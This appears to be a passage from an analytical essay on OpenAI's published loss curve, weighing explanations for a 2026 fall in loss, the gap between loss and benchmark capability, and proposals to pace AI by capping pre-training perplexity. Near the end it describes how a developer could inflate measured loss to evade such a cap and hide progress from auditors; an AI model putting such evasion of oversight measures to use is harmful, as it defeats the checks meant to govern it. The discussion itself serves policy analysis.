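Progress along the slower line was also uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than the line falls over the whole period up to the break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which a year before the break had already reached about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI then went back to models with higher loss.

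Critics have suggested several reasons why the break might mislead, including a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o increased it to about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of them harder to predict. If a model's total loss over a file of 1,000 tokens is 900, its average loss is 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the file into 950 tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to 0.95, although the model predicts the file as well as before. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the switch may have hidden some progress around 2024 and made the flat stretch look flatter. It would not explain a steep fall two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

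Another worry is the test set, which OpenAI acknowledges is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Much of the sampling error should cancel between models tested on the same text, as it does between checkpoints tested on the same questions. Ord's stronger point is that the text is code and developers now train their models on more code, so loss on code could fall faster than loss on other text.

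The best evidence on this comes from open models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of open base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and swapping one for another did not change the study's main result. OpenAI's training mix could still be more lopsided than the open models' mixes.

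A third explanation is that the fall is real but unlikely to last. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and used computing power it previously couldn't. gw considers this the default explanation and thinks METR should have included it.

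The gains from a backlog can be averaged over the years in which it built up. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and a model that existed by November 2026, or about 0.04 a year. That is twice METR's slower rate and about a quarter of the faster one. If gw is right, this average may be a better guide to the long run than either rate, though it doesn't account for larger budgets or for AI speeding up the research.

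Anthropic's figures fit the backlog explanation fairly well. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's reading of the curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A developer with no backlog should show a smaller break. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster too. The two companies used different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

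### What post-training adds

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, when a model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. This makes it useful for studying pre-training alone but limits it as a measure of finished models. Techkoll reports Kaplan's finding that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss.

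Kaplan measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. OpenAI's flat years show the gap between the two measures. In this period OpenAI released both GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o3, which reasons at length first. The o1-mini model, OpenAI's first reasoning model in Epoch AI's series, scored 136.6 in September 2024. Scores then rose to 147.1 with o3 in April 2025 and 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, a gain of 13 points in eleven months. Models that don't reason at length have gained about 6 points a year.

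Outsiders can't be sure which base models GPT-4o and o3 use. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses that OpenAI built the released o3 on GPT-4.1, and that the o3 it had shown four months earlier was a different model. Some of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 could therefore come from pre-training, but probably not much if the base models' losses were as close as the flat curve suggests.

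Reasoning at length can raise a model's benchmark score without changing its loss, because loss is calculated without letting the model reason first. In the line "37 × 48 = 1,776", for example, the loss on the answer depends on the probability that the model gives to "1,776" immediately after the equals sign. A reasoning model may do no better than its base model at that point. On a benchmark, however, it can first write that 37 × 50 is 1,850 and that 37 × 2 is 74, then subtract to get the right answer. OpenAI likewise notes in its post that this chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

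According to Raschka, pre-training gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that gives it tools and manages its work) lets it apply that knowledge. Loss measures only what pre-training contributes.

Ivanov estimated how much models improve without lower loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. A linear formula predicted each model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for the tokenizer. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that improvement (35% to 75%) did not require lower loss.

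The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI, but the sample is only 19 models, and release date is a proxy for everything that changed over time. That includes better reinforcement learning and possibly more training on material that resembles the benchmarks, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in newer models. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

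### Breaks at different times

So far, neither ECI nor METR's own index shows a break matching the sudden improvement in OpenAI's loss, though one should appear if better pre-training makes models more capable. The AI blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that ECI scores had already begun rising faster before then, and at a different time for each company.

| Developer | Measure | When the trend steepened | By how much |
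|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ECI | Mid to late 2024 | About 2 times |
| Anthropic | ECI | Late 2025 | About 2 times |
| OpenAI | Loss | February 2026 | About 7 times |
| Anthropic | Loss | 2026, less clearly | Not stated |

nostalgebraist suspects that both ECI breaks have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. This agrees with Kaplan's account of what reinforcement learning did, although the data for each company are sparse.

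Three METR researchers suggested an explanation for the missing break in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They think models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens. Progress in the second can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss. Models can use output tokens flexibly on both indexes, so scores on each reflect both kinds of progress, and the balance between the two has varied over time among OpenAI's models.

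This explains why ECI rose while loss was flat, but it explains less easily why ECI didn't rise even faster once loss began to fall. If every fall of 0.01 in loss added one point to the index, pre-training would have contributed about 2 points a year before February 2026 and 16 afterwards. For the index to keep rising at a steady 17 points a year, the contribution from everything else would have to drop from 15 points to 1 just as pre-training's contribution rose. The index may instead respond much more weakly to loss on code than this example assumes, or with a delay. METR publishes such notes as unfinished work with less review than its reports, and presents this one as a possible explanation.

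### The range of scores that post-training can reach

A developer may be able to forecast the best score a model would reach with good post-training, but can't forecast the finished model's actual score from pre-training alone. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated that best score in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and 2,000 new ones. They used pre-training compute instead of loss because compute can be estimated even for models with no published loss on a common text.

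For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, rather than to the best score, because outliers are common. The fitting method penalises a model one point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model one point below, so about 2% of models score above it. The table gives the curve's height at 10^24 FLOPs, enough to train a model of 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens.

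| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Did later models keep to the curve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Not entirely |
| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Exams, harder than MMLU | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | 53.9% | No, they exceeded it |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Yes |
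| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On the four benchmarks marked "yes", the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Most periods lasted only three months, and the test covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had also used. The test therefore supports forecasts for the next few releases of similar size, but provides little evidence about a run ten times larger.

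Base models scored close to what post-trained models could reach on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Across model families, base models' scores often fell as compute rose, whereas the attainable score rose consistently. A weak mathematics score at the end of pre-training is therefore poor evidence that the finished model will be weak at mathematics, while a weak score on a knowledge test is more informative.

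### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. An advantage of limiting loss rather than compute is that the limit also covers better algorithms, which reach a lower loss with the same compute. But if Ivanov's estimate carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, because post-training would continue.

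Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing base models could become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone, and that these could then build smarter systems despite the cap. They also expect companies to keep discovering better pre-training methods that the cap stops them from using. Anyone who got past the cap, by violating it or through theft, could then advance very quickly. They still support the proposal, preferably with limits on research into pre-training methods as well.

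A developer could also raise a model's loss without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice an infinite perplexity, but a milder version would be harder to spot. If a model gave one token in every hundred a probability e^10 (about 22,000) times lower than it should, its average loss would rise by 0.10, which would hide two thirds of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76.

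Even a sound measurement of loss is hard to interpret when the floor, the E of the scaling law, is unknown. Pachocki lists this among the difficulties. If the floor on OpenAI's test were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove about a sixth.

The loss curve also doesn't show which abilities will appear at a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI could link groundbreaking mathematics to a loss of 0.76 only after a model with that loss had produced it. For a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, OpenAI forecast "further transformative capabilities" but did not name any. To find out whether a model at that level could, for example, carry out a cyberattack, a developer would have to test it directly, and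 test again as post-training improved.
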